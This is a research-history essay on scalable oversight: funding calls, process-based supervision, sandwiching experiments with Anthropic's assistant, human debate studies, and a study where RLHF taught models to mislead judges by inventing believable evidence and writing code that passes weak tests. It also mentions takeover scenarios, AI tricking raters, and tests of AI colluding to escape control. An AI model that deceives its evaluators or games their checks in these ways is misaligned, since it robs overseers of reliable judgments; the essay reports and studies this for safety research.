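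She therefore asked for ways to help people judge AI that knows more than they do. She especially wanted projects that trained GPT-3 or a similar model, and projects in which non-experts evaluated work that needs expertise, such as legal advice or physics answers. She also wanted to know how much results improved as people put more labor into feedback. These projects were close to the ones she had described in March. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models, so university researchers without their own models could run such experiments.

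### How the call used Christiano's stories

Christiano's 2019 story appears in the call only as further reading. For more detail on the scenarios in the call, Open Philanthropy pointed first to a draft report by Joseph Carlsmith, one of its researchers, and then to other works that "may also be useful." In the draft of the call, these were two posts by Christiano ("What failure looks like" and "Another (outer) alignment failure story"), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. The published version added a report by Richard Ngo and listed it before Christiano's posts.

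The note with these references is attached to the claims that AI might seek power and that competition might push people to use unsafe systems, not to the description of inadequate feedback. So the funder thought Christiano's stories worth reading, but cited them for the danger of a takeover rather than as the source of the measurement problem.

Cotra's description is better evidence that the story mattered. It includes theft, captured regulators and false reports of success, all of which appear in Part I of Christiano's 2019 post. The resemblance is too close to be an accident, but Cotra may not have got the idea from the post, since she had also discussed her March proposal with Christiano.

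### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy required applicants to explain how their projects would help prevent the failures it had listed, or otherwise make an AI takeover less likely, and promised to examine the answers critically. This gave researchers who had never worked on alignment a reason to connect their work to it, at least in their proposals.

In April 2022 the funder announced its awards. The first version of Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* put the total at $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy raised the figure to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and in May 2025 it rose again to $16,604,737, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. (Good Ventures is the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.)

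| Research direction | Recipients named in the 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 |
| Interpretability | 6 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

The funder didn't publish how it divided the total among the directions. If all 24 recipients had received the same amount, about $4.8 million would have gone to human feedback, but the grants may have differed greatly in size.

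The original recipients for human feedback were Yoav Artzi at Cornell, Samuel Bowman at New York University, Greg Durrett at the University of Texas at Austin, Faramarz Fekri at Georgia Tech, Mohit Iyyer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Victor Veitch at the University of Chicago, and Gabriel Recchia, listed without an institution. The later lists leave out Recchia and add Daniel Kang at the University of Illinois. Almost all worked at universities, where few people had studied how to supervise AI with more knowledge than the people judging it.

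Bowman's group is the clearest link between the call and the work Cotra had asked for. In 2022, Bowman and researchers at Anthropic ran one of the first sandwiching experiments, which he said was meant to help supervise AI that outperforms its supervisors. In June 2022, Open Philanthropy also recommended $40,000 over three years for a project he led to develop a dataset and methods for aligning language models, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*. But Bowman was in contact with alignment researchers before the awards and had commented on a draft of Anthropic's first alignment paper in 2021, so the money may have expanded an interest he already had.

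### DeepMind's two teams

Geoffrey Irving led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on the measurement problem. In a May 2022 hiring notice, DeepMind said the team aimed to make capable AI do what people want "even when it is difficult for humans to know what that is." The team wanted to remove factual errors, subtle biases and deception that people would normally miss, either because they reason badly or because the AI is too capable for them to follow.

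The team had a three-part plan. First, AI would explain its work to human judges, cite evidence and argue against itself when it was wrong. Second, researchers would try to make sure that these explanations matched how the AI had reached its answer. Third, they would attack their own models to find failures that didn't appear in normal use. The first part needed the second because an AI could decide what to do and then invent a convincing justification. The second wasn't enough alone, since a full record of the AI's reasoning might run to terabytes, too long for anyone to read. Even with both, judges would miss rare failures unless somebody looked for them.

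The plan developed Irving's 2018 debate proposal, which the team listed among its earlier work. By 2022 the team thought the idea was best understood as "agents should critique themselves," with debate as one way to do it. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) discussed three of the team's projects as steps toward debate. One used language models to search for inputs that made another model misbehave, another trained a model to support its answers with quotations, and the third studied how uncertain a reward model should be about its scores. The team also advertised for a cognitive scientist to run experiments on people, because its methods depend on how well people judge.

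DeepMind's other group, the Alignment Team, concentrated on AI that knowingly acts against its designers' wishes. One of its many small projects investigated how AI might become so sophisticated that people could judge it only by its results, not its reasoning. That is very close to what happens in both of Christiano's stories. Rohin Shah, who had praised the 2019 story, worked on this team, so its members would have known the argument even without citing it. The two teams later merged, and Google DeepMind kept "amplified oversight," or AI help for human judges, as one of the new team's main subjects.

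### Ought: judge the reasoning, not the result

The research organization Ought had long been interested in questions whose answers cannot be checked quickly. In a talk about decisions such as whether to have a medical procedure, its founder Andreas Stuhlmüller argued that people know how to train machine learning systems only when they have clear metrics or can easily judge the output. Ought was turning GPT-3 into Elicit, a research assistant that helps with reviews of scientific literature.

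In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun explained the principle behind it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes supervising AI by rewarding good outcomes from supervising it by checking the process, meaning each step of the work. Engineers relied on process when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work. Nobody had launched one like it before, but they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it. Somebody deciding whether to take iron supplements can't wait decades to see the outcome, but can look for studies, discard those that weren't randomized or didn't include people like them, and combine the rest.

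An AI that advises a business could learn in either way. Developers could reward it for whatever decisions raised profits, or train it to suggest decisions that a human supervisor, with good tools for thinking them through, approves in advance. To use the second method on a large task, they have to divide it into steps that make sense separately, as amplification does. Ought called dividing tasks this way the fundamental problem for such systems.

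Ought gave two reasons for preferring to supervise the process. The immediate one was that it helps with long-range forecasts, policy and research, where results come too late to train on. Outcome-based training works much better for keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations than for these tasks. Christiano had drawn nearly the same contrast in 2019, between persuading someone and helping them understand.

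The longer-term reason was safety. Ought argued that developers rely on proxies that don't fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good," and that AI would exploit the difference as it became more capable. Ought based its product on this worry about measurement. It thanked Christiano for discussions. *Thoughts on process based supervision* reports that Holden Karnofsky later cited Ought's post when he recommended the method, but said he got the idea mainly from Christiano.

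Ought admitted that the method might lose to training the whole system at once, which can usually improve any single score, even if the separate steps then stop making sense. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way had replaced systems with carefully designed parts. Ought hoped that if early advanced AI caused trouble, developers would switch to its method for the most important uses, provided somebody had already worked out how to do so.

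Supervising the process removes the reward for faking the final result, but a person's approval of each step is also a proxy, and the method doesn't give supervisors any knowledge they lack.

### DeepMind tests the idea on school mathematics

Seven months after Ought's post, a DeepMind team that included Irving compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The team trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model to write out step-by-step solutions to a set of grade-school problems with whole-number answers. One version started from five worked examples and learned from its own solutions that reached the right number. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

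The researchers counted wrong answers, then had people look for mistakes in the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each model. The worry about proxies shaped this second measurement, which they included for safety reasons because checking only the final answer would miss those mistakes.

| How the model learned and chose its answers | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
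| Rewarded for right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers; reward model picked the best solution | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions; reward model picked the best solution | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Someone who looked only at the answers would think the first two models were about equally good, since they would get about 765 and 777 of 1,000 problems right. But about 151 of the first model's right answers would rest on faulty reasoning, compared with about 89 of the second's. In one example, the first model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still correctly calculated how many masks he used.

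The estimates of faulty reasoning are rough because the raters often disagreed. For the first model, the estimate was about 8 percent if both raters had to find a mistake and 32 percent if one was enough. For the second, it was about 5 percent and 18 percent.

Rewarding only the answer also required much less human-written text, between one and four tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. A developer who needs only correct numbers would have little reason to collect full solutions.

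The reward models in the table were trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right number, yet their judgments of individual steps agreed with human judgments 85 percent of the time, and with whether the final answer was right only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a sensible step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the first model against such a reward model instead of directly on right answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

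They warned against expecting the same outside mathematics. Bad mathematical reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards good reasoning too. In other work, bad behavior can improve the score. For example, an assistant might manipulate its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

This is also why they thought process-based feedback might matter more for advanced AI. Suppose developers reward an assistant for its users' total satisfaction over a year. The assistant can earn more reward by getting users to want things that are easier to provide. If people instead rate each suggestion when the assistant makes it, the assistant might still influence what users want, but training wouldn't reward it for those later changes. Uesato and colleagues cited Cotra's 2022 argument about takeover for the extreme case, in which an AI seizes control of its own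 feedback.

They also considered improving the measurements whenever somebody catches the AI tampering. They objected that this fixes "the most easily-noticed problems" and may leave the causes in place. The repairs in Christiano's 2021 story have the same weakness.

The experiment didn't test the hardest part of the problem, because the people checking the steps could see a correct solution to each question. Nobody would have one for a question beyond human knowledge. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that judging a process takes more understanding than judging its result. For example, judging the steps of designing a computer chip takes more expertise than measuring how much power the chip uses. They suggested that amplification and debate could help, so supervising the process still depended on those plans from 2018.

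### Groups that gave other reasons

Redwood Research began its first project in August 2021. Redwood's chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, had written the amplification paper with Christiano. Christiano suggested the project and sat on Redwood's board with Karnofsky and Nate Thomas, the chief executive. Despite these connections, the project was about a different problem.

Redwood Research wanted a language model to continue stories without ever describing an injury or writing noticeably worse. The team trained a classifier, a second model that predicted whether people would say a passage involved someone getting hurt, and threw away any continuation it rated as risky. By late September the classifier still made mistakes, such as accepting the sentence "It had the effect that you'd expect" after a narrator fired a gun at a man.

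Redwood was studying failures that people can recognize, like the one in that sentence. It was thinking of a future AI that must never do certain things, such as deceive its creators, and it assumed that people would have a slow way to recognize them, perhaps through amplification. The task was to make a fast check that never let one through. Shlegeris compared the project to OpenAI's work on summaries, except that Redwood focused on the worst output instead of the average one. When Redwood published its results in May 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave the same reason, citing high-stakes settings where a single failure could be a catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler had been first author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on human preferences, so he knew the measurement problem well and had chosen to work on something else.

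In December 2021 Anthropic's first alignment paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), gave a more general reason to work on alignment directly. Askell, Bai and colleagues thought researchers had once had a good excuse not to, because no capable general-purpose AI existed to study, but large language models now filled that gap. They wanted to build an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. If they succeeded, researchers would have a baseline to test and improve, and if they kept failing, researchers would learn which problems were hardest. Cotra had made much the same argument for practicing on existing models.

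Their experiments mostly tested simple methods. They gave models 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant to imitate. The models had up to 52 billion parameters, and the conversations improved their behavior without making the large ones less capable. They also compared training models on good examples with training them on which of two answers is better. Comparisons worked much better when answers ranged from poor to excellent, as summaries do, but little better when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes a test or fails it.

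The measurement worry comes up only briefly in the paper. Askell and colleagues feared that a model imitating an honest expert might only seem honest about its own abilities. They also noted that amplification and debate might depend on how well models learn human preferences. They thanked Christiano for discussions and Jan Leike for comments.

By March 2023 the worry had become more prominent at Anthropic. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares people who supervise very capable AI to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The research Anthropic was most excited about included ways of supervising more capable AI, interpretability, training on good processes and the study of how models generalize. Anthropic considered a wide range of possibilities plausible, from existing methods being nearly enough to alignment being impossible, so it chose projects that might help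 in several of them rather than base its research on one account of the danger.

### The 2025 call and after

Open Philanthropy's next large call for technical research, its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, was much broader and set aside about $40 million for 21 research areas. One of them, "reward hacking of human oversight," covers the same worry about measurement. The funder asked when AI systems trick their raters into giving undeserved high scores, and how serious the problem is in practice. In 2021 it had asked mainly for ways to help the raters.

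The funder marked eight areas as favorites, but not this one. The favorites included AI that pretends to share its developers' goals during training, messages with hidden meanings, and tests of whether AI systems could work together to escape human control. The funder was especially interested in running those tests on supervision methods such as debate. Whether an AI trying to defeat debate could succeed had become a more urgent question than whether debate would help an honest judge.

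The funder's explanation of its motives changed in the same direction. It was most concerned that AI might develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users. It gave bad measurement as one reason existing methods might not prevent this, since a sufficiently capable AI could defeat RLHF by exploiting its reward or deceiving the people who supervise it. The funder cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Cotra, and a paper by Ngo and colleagues on this point.

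Open Philanthropy later changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026, was for work on AI governance, not new ways of training or supervising models. Another technical call seems likely, because MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a placement with the funder's technical team, lists writing a section of a future call among the possible tasks.

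## 2021 and 2022: the first sandwiching experiments

Cotra proposed sandwiching in March 2021. Researchers then discussed what a good test would need, and Samuel Bowman's group at New York University asked people to judge written debates about short stories. The debates made no clear difference. On 4 November 2022, Bowman and colleagues published an experiment based on Cotra's proposal, which they still described as untested. In that experiment, people who could chat with an AI assistant answered far more questions correctly than people working alone.

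### What a good test needs

In 2021 an alignment researcher who liked Cotra's proposal listed what a sandwiching project should have:

- a trustworthy way to score the result, from experts or some other source of right answers
- a model that can do the task better than the people supervising it
- room for improvement, because a new oversight method has nothing to add if simple training on the supervisors' ratings already works well
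- a simple plan that seems likely to succeed

Room for improvement is the hardest of these to arrange. If a model does badly because it isn't capable enough, the easiest remedy is a bigger model. The researcher preferred tasks where a bigger model would do no better, because the failure would then come from what people had trained the model to do.

One possible project was to have a model answer questions about a long document while its supervisors saw only pieces of about 200 tokens. People who had read the whole document would provide the right answers. William Saunders, who later worked on OpenAI's critics, suggested training three models. One would judge whether a passage supports an answer, another would search the document for the most convincing passage, and the third would choose the answer with the best support. This method could fail if a passage gives a false impression out of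 context.

The project got full marks for its scoring but only 2 out of 5 for room for improvement. A model trained on documents short enough for the supervisors to read might do nearly as well on long ones. Many questions could also be answered from a single passage, which makes supervision too easy. Still, most of the 2022 experiments similarly created their non-experts by limiting people's reading time.

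### When a model can stand in for a person

Bowman spent a sabbatical at Anthropic in 2022 and planned to run sandwiching experiments there. These experiments are slow because a person may need tens of minutes for each question, and a new experiment usually takes several weeks to set up. Colleagues kept asking him whether a weaker language model could play the non-expert, which would cut the wait to a few hours.

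He could see some uses for this, such as having a small model judge a debate between two stronger ones about exam questions, or having a model that can read only short texts question one that has read a whole book. But if the weak and strong models are two sizes of the same assistant, the weak one should pass on every question and accept the answer. The weak model has nothing to supervise unless researchers deliberately make the strong one unreliable. Debate does this by requiring one side to defend a wrong answer, but many other methods don't.

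A commenter suggested a chess experiment in which a weak program would take advice from a strong one that sometimes recommended a random move, or from one trained to lose so subtly that only a good player would notice. Bowman wasn't sure that extracting good advice from noise was a problem specific to alignment. The program that loses subtly seems much closer to the alignment problem, because the weak player will accept its bad moves whenever they look good. Random mistakes are easier to deal with, since asking again will often expose them.

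Another commenter thought debates over fixed answers left out the interesting part, getting a person's goals across to a more capable model. Bowman saw weak models mainly as a quick way to find out which methods were worth trying on people. He still gave priority to experiments with people, because any real method would eventually depend on them and researchers had little practice working with them.

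### Anthropic's experiment

Bowman and colleagues describe sandwiching research as two nested loops. In the inner loop, non-experts use or train a model and keep changing their approach until they are convinced it works. Experts then check the result. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the oversight method and start again. They aim for a method that non-experts can use successfully on the first attempt without experts to correct them, because nobody will be able to serve as the expert once a model outperforms everyone.

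Their own experiment was much simpler. People answered four-option multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The others came from QuALITY, a set of questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly stories. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five.

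Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for right answers. The researchers left out one person from each task who scored too high without the assistant, at 84 percent on the exams and 89 percent on the stories. These two seemed unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, so they didn't count as the non-experts the test required.

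The researchers also tested the model alone. In the simplest version, it just picked an answer. In the best version, it wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a reward model chose the most promising attempt, and the model used that attempt to answer. For exam questions, it also saw five other questions with their answers.

To work out the share of the gap closed, subtract the accuracy of unaided people from the accuracy of the method, then divide by the difference between experts and unaided people. For a person with the assistant on MMLU, this gives

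$$\frac{75.4-57.2}{90.0-57.2}=\frac{18.2}{32.8}\approx 55\%.$$

| Who answered | MMLU | Share of gap closed | QuALITY | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 0% | 48.6% | 0% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 27% | 50.0% | 3% |
| Model alone, simplest version | 57.2% | 0% | 59.2% | 24% |
| Model alone, best version | 65.6% | 26% | 66.9% | 41% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 55% | 76.8% | 63% |
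| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 63% | 86.0% | 83% |
| Experts (estimated) | 90.0% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

A person with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the best version of the model alone, and much higher than a person alone. So people could often tell when the assistant was wrong, or get it to do better, rather than just copying its answers.

The model barely fit the sandwiching setup on MMLU, because its simplest version did exactly as well as one unaided person and its best version did no better than four unaided people voting. It had a clear advantage on QuALITY because it had the whole story, which people didn't have time to read.

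### How firm the percentages are

With only 100 questions per condition, an accuracy figure could easily be off by 4 points by chance. On MMLU, a 4-point error in the assisted score would change the share of the gap closed by about 12 percentage points. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but the shares are rough estimates.

Excluding the two best participants affects the results less than one might expect. Counting the person excluded on MMLU raises unaided accuracy to about 62.6 percent. Even if the assistant had lowered this person's accuracy to the level of the others, the group would still have closed about 47 percent of the gap on MMLU and, on the same assumption, 55 percent on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding these people made it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help.

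The expert scores are less reliable, since no panel of experts took the whole test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8 percent. It used the scores of 95th-percentile test-takers on the original exams, such as 87 percent on the US medical licensing exam, and educated guesses where it had no data.

The unaided score also depends on which non-experts are tested. Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to give MMLU questions to people, but the 2020 paper reports that ordinary online workers got 34.5 percent right. Measured from that score, an assisted score of 75.4 percent closes 74 percent of the gap, though those workers might not have reached 75.4 percent with the assistant. Two experiments can report closing very different shares of the gap with equally good methods just because they hired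 different people.

The "experts" in the QuALITY dataset were ordinary readers with as much time as they wanted. *QuALITY* (2021) paid these readers a bonus for agreeing with the majority and discarded questions that most of them found ambiguous or unanswerable. This made the answer key reliable, but the experts' advantage over the non-experts was reading time, so the dataset is weak evidence about people who couldn't understand the answer however long they had.

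### How people used the assistant

Participants came to trust the assistant on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, many asked it to define terms before asking for the answer, so that they wouldn't start out believing something false. They also asked in a separate conversation whether each option was true or false. Participants could press a button to wipe the assistant's memory, which was useful because the assistant tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. People exchanged about 11 messages with it per exam question and reset it twice.

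The assistant accepted corrections readily, sometimes too readily. If a participant misunderstood a question, it often went along with the misunderstanding.

For stories, the most reliable method was to ask for a quotation and search the text for it. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive detail that people could search for, such as a radium gun. One question was about how a night in a pleasure palace had hurt a space captain called Dennis, apart from the expense. The participant asked the assistant separately about the pirate who escaped, a mugging, a girlfriend and a stay in rehab, because each appeared in one of the answer options. The assistant said that Dennis had been mugged, then described a space battle with no mugging in it, but the participant still chose the right answer.

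In this case the participant could notice that the explanation didn't fit the claim. People could also check the assistant against the text of the story, which they couldn't do with the exam questions. This may be why their confidence became more accurate on stories when they had the assistant, but less accurate on exams. The average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy fell from 17 to 7 points on QuALITY and rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU.

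### Confident mistakes

The vote combined the answers of four people, giving more weight to those who were more confident. It reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, on 84 of the exam questions, but only 81 percent of these answers were right. It reached the same confidence on 89 of the story questions, and 88 percent of those answers were right.

That means the group was at its most confident on about 16 of the 22 exam questions and 11 of the 14 story questions it got wrong. Someone who kept only the most confident answers would have discarded between a tenth and a sixth of all answers and raised accuracy by only 2 or 3 percentage points. If developers had then trained a model on the remaining answers as though they were certain, nearly one in five of the exam answers it learned from would have been wrong.

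The voting rule may have made this worse. It multiplied people's probabilities, so four people who were each 80 percent sure of the same answer could produce a combined confidence above 99 percent. Multiplying makes sense when people make mistakes independently, but all four had consulted the same assistant, so one plausible falsehood could mislead them all.

Bowman and colleagues give an example of such a falsehood. An exam question asked which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The correct answer was authoritarian. The participant followed the recommended method, asking about the options in separate conversations. The assistant said in one that a democratic leader's group had been the most productive, and in another that authoritarian leadership had not produced the most work. The participant chose "democratic."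 Starting a new conversation exposes mistakes that vary between conversations, but it makes a repeated mistake look more credible.

### How it differed from Cotra's design

Cotra wanted non-experts to train a model to do the task well on its own, whereas Bowman's participants could only talk to a model that was already trained. Bowman and colleagues argue that succeeding this way is nearly as good, because developers could later train the model on the answers people had obtained with its help. But training under weak supervision can teach a model to fool its supervisors, as happened with the robot hand. The assistant got no reward for convincing participants during the experiment, so it had no chance to learn what would fool them.

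The experiment used an answer key in place of experts. This kept it cheap but limited it to questions with one clear answer, whereas Cotra had wanted fuzzy tasks such as giving advice. Using an answer key also changed the target, which in Cotra's test is how well the model performs when experts train it. The 90 percent on MMLU is instead an estimate of how well experts do without any model. If experts could have trained the model to only 85 percent, the participants would have closed 65 percent of the gap that better supervision could close, rather than 55 percent.

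Participants also saw the right answer after each question. Wentworth had insisted that no expert data should reach the non-experts, because people supervising a model that knows more than they do won't find out which of their methods work. Bowman and colleagues allowed this feedback so that participants would try more strategies. Participants don't seem to have learned much from it, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves of the questions.

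The instructions may have helped more. In them, the researchers told people working on the stories that the assistant would get fewer than three quarters of the answers right if they simply asked it, and passed on advice from earlier participants. Knowing how far to trust an assistant is a large part of supervising it, and the researchers knew how accurate this one was only because they had the answer key.

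It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from knowledge the model already had. Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned if it does a task badly when simply asked but would do it well after a modest intervention, such as being shown a few examples. They took the success of people who used the assistant as initial evidence that the model was misaligned to some degree. But participants also contributed their own knowledge and common sense. When a person gets a fact from the assistant and does the arithmetic themselves, the right answer doesn't show that the model could have produced it. Demski had raised the same doubt about GPT-3, and the experiment couldn't settle it.

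Bowman and colleagues set out to show that existing models and questions could support sandwiching experiments, and they succeeded. They didn't claim to have found a method fit for important decisions. They hoped others would test debate, recursive reward modeling and similar methods in the same way.

### Debates that did not help readers

Bowman's group had already tested a simple form of debate on people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used a draft version of QuALITY, with people in place of AI debaters. They hired 14 experienced writers to read whole stories and argue for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could run to 500 characters and included one to three quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents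 if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story and choose between the two answers. They saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers in earlier tests. On these questions, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the quotations, and 71.7 percent with both the quotations and the arguments.

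So quotations helped judges a little, and adding arguments did not help them further. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. Judges were also about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. An AI trained to win these debates would therefore get some reward for writing more.

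Perhaps the arguments failed because nobody answered them. In Irving's 2018 proposal, a debater who lies risks being exposed by the opponent, but these writers worked independently. In October 2022 the group reported a second experiment, in which other writers replied to each argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 in a trial round, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment and the option not to answer if they weren't sure.

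Judges who saw the story and quotations were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.1 percent. Those who also read the arguments were right 72.8 percent of the time and wrong 20.4 percent, a small decline that could easily be due to chance. Reading the replies changed almost nothing. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that answering paid off only when a judge was at least 75 percent sure, judges gave wrong answers 13 or 14 percent of the time with or without arguments.

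Careless writing doesn't explain the result. The researchers gave a sample of the arguments an average rating of more than 7 out of 10, and at least 85 percent of the replies they checked addressed the argument they were meant to answer. But some questions were a poor fit for debate. When a question asks about the mood of a story, both answers may be defensible, so the honest side has no lie to expose.

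### Why the assistant helped and the debates did not

The studies made different comparisons. Bowman's unaided participants had only five minutes with the story, while the judges in the second debate study had useful quotations even when they saw no arguments. Much of the assistant's help on QuALITY was finding the right passage. The debate studies gave that help to both groups and measured what the arguments added. Their judges also chose between two answers instead of four and were already right about three quarters of the time, so they had less room to improve.

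People could also question the assistant. If an answer seemed odd, they could ask for evidence, rephrase the question or start again. The judges in the debate studies had only what the writers had chosen to include.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), including Bowman, offered similar explanations in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, after debate had worked better in their own experiment. Their judges could question the debaters and keep a debate going, so a debater could never be sure of having the last word. The judges also saw only what the debaters quoted from the story. Judges who can skim a story may learn more that way than from arguments, and so give little attention to the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, likewise treat the 2022 results as a finding about short debates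 with limited access to information, not about debate in general.

But the most important difference for the failure stories is that half of the debate writers were trying to mislead the judges. They earned five times as much for success with a wrong answer in the first study and nearly four times as much in the second. Anthropic had trained its assistant to be helpful, and its errors were mostly not attempts to mislead. Bowman's result is therefore good evidence that people can get useful work from an unreliable model, but weak evidence about a model that has learned to exploit its judges. The debate studies tested something closer to that danger, and their methods didn't protect people from it.

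### The motives the researchers gave

Bowman and colleagues wanted to supervise models reliably, even when the models know things people don't or deliberately mislead them. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for this problem and the papers on debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling for possible solutions. They say their general plan for sandwiching research closely follows Cotra's proposal, though they simplified it for this first experiment, and they borrow her example of getting medical advice from GPT-3. Without her post, the experiment would have had a different design. Cotra, Irving, Leike and Saunders also gave them comments.

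They don't cite either of Christiano's failure stories or Cotra's July 2022 argument about takeover. The closest works they cite are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which uses the example of a stolen diamond. They cite Bostrom for the narrow point that encouraging long-term planning in very capable AI may be dangerous. They cite the report for the possibility that a model's answers to direct questions may not reveal all the information it has. This was a limitation of their method, since participants could only ask the model questions.

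Parrish and colleagues had more everyday motives for the two debate papers. They worried that question-answering systems produce convincing falsehoods that people can't check, and compared their approach to courtrooms and political debates. They took the idea of debate from Irving and colleagues and don't mention catastrophe. In the first paper, from April 2022, they thank Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung, Apple and the US National Science Foundation for funding. Open Philanthropy announced its award to Bowman the same month, so that award can't explain why his group started testing debate on people.

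## 2023 to 2026: tests of weak judges over stronger models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded models for convincing people, which Anthropic's 2022 experiment had not done. They found that people then approved more wrong answers. From 2023 on, other researchers tested whether weak judges can still get good work from a stronger model. The judges often can, but nearly all the evidence comes from tasks where somebody already had the right answers.

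### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen and colleagues used RLHF on two small models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 chose between two answers to questions about the QuALITY stories and wrote an argument for its choice. DeepSeek Coder wrote programs to solve puzzles. People then judged the models' work on 250 questions and 250 puzzles, without knowing whether it came from before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each question and could read the story. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

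For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about these stories, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

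| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before RLHF | Wrong work approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of work that was really correct barely changed. (The last two columns cover only the questions and puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

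People spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. These programs had fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, which led people to rely on tests instead of working out what the code did. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8 percent of the full tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the one written before, but it was the only one that passed every test people wrote. On the story questions, Llama 2 learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more believable evidence.

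Wen and colleagues cite "What failure looks like" in their introduction when they warn that RLHF could leave people wrongly believing they are in control.

### A dispute about the missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that when they reran the story experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

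They traced this to the training code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 89 percent of the shortened stories contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. So the model could usually only guess, and the reward model could score only how convincing the guess sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during RLHF. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They ran these tests only with the Chatbot Arena reward model and didn't repeat them on people.

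Chandna and colleagues published their critique with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who said they had built the flaws into the reward models on purpose. They said that real evaluators often have no time to check a long article, and that many developers shorten texts because they lack the computing power to train on long ones.

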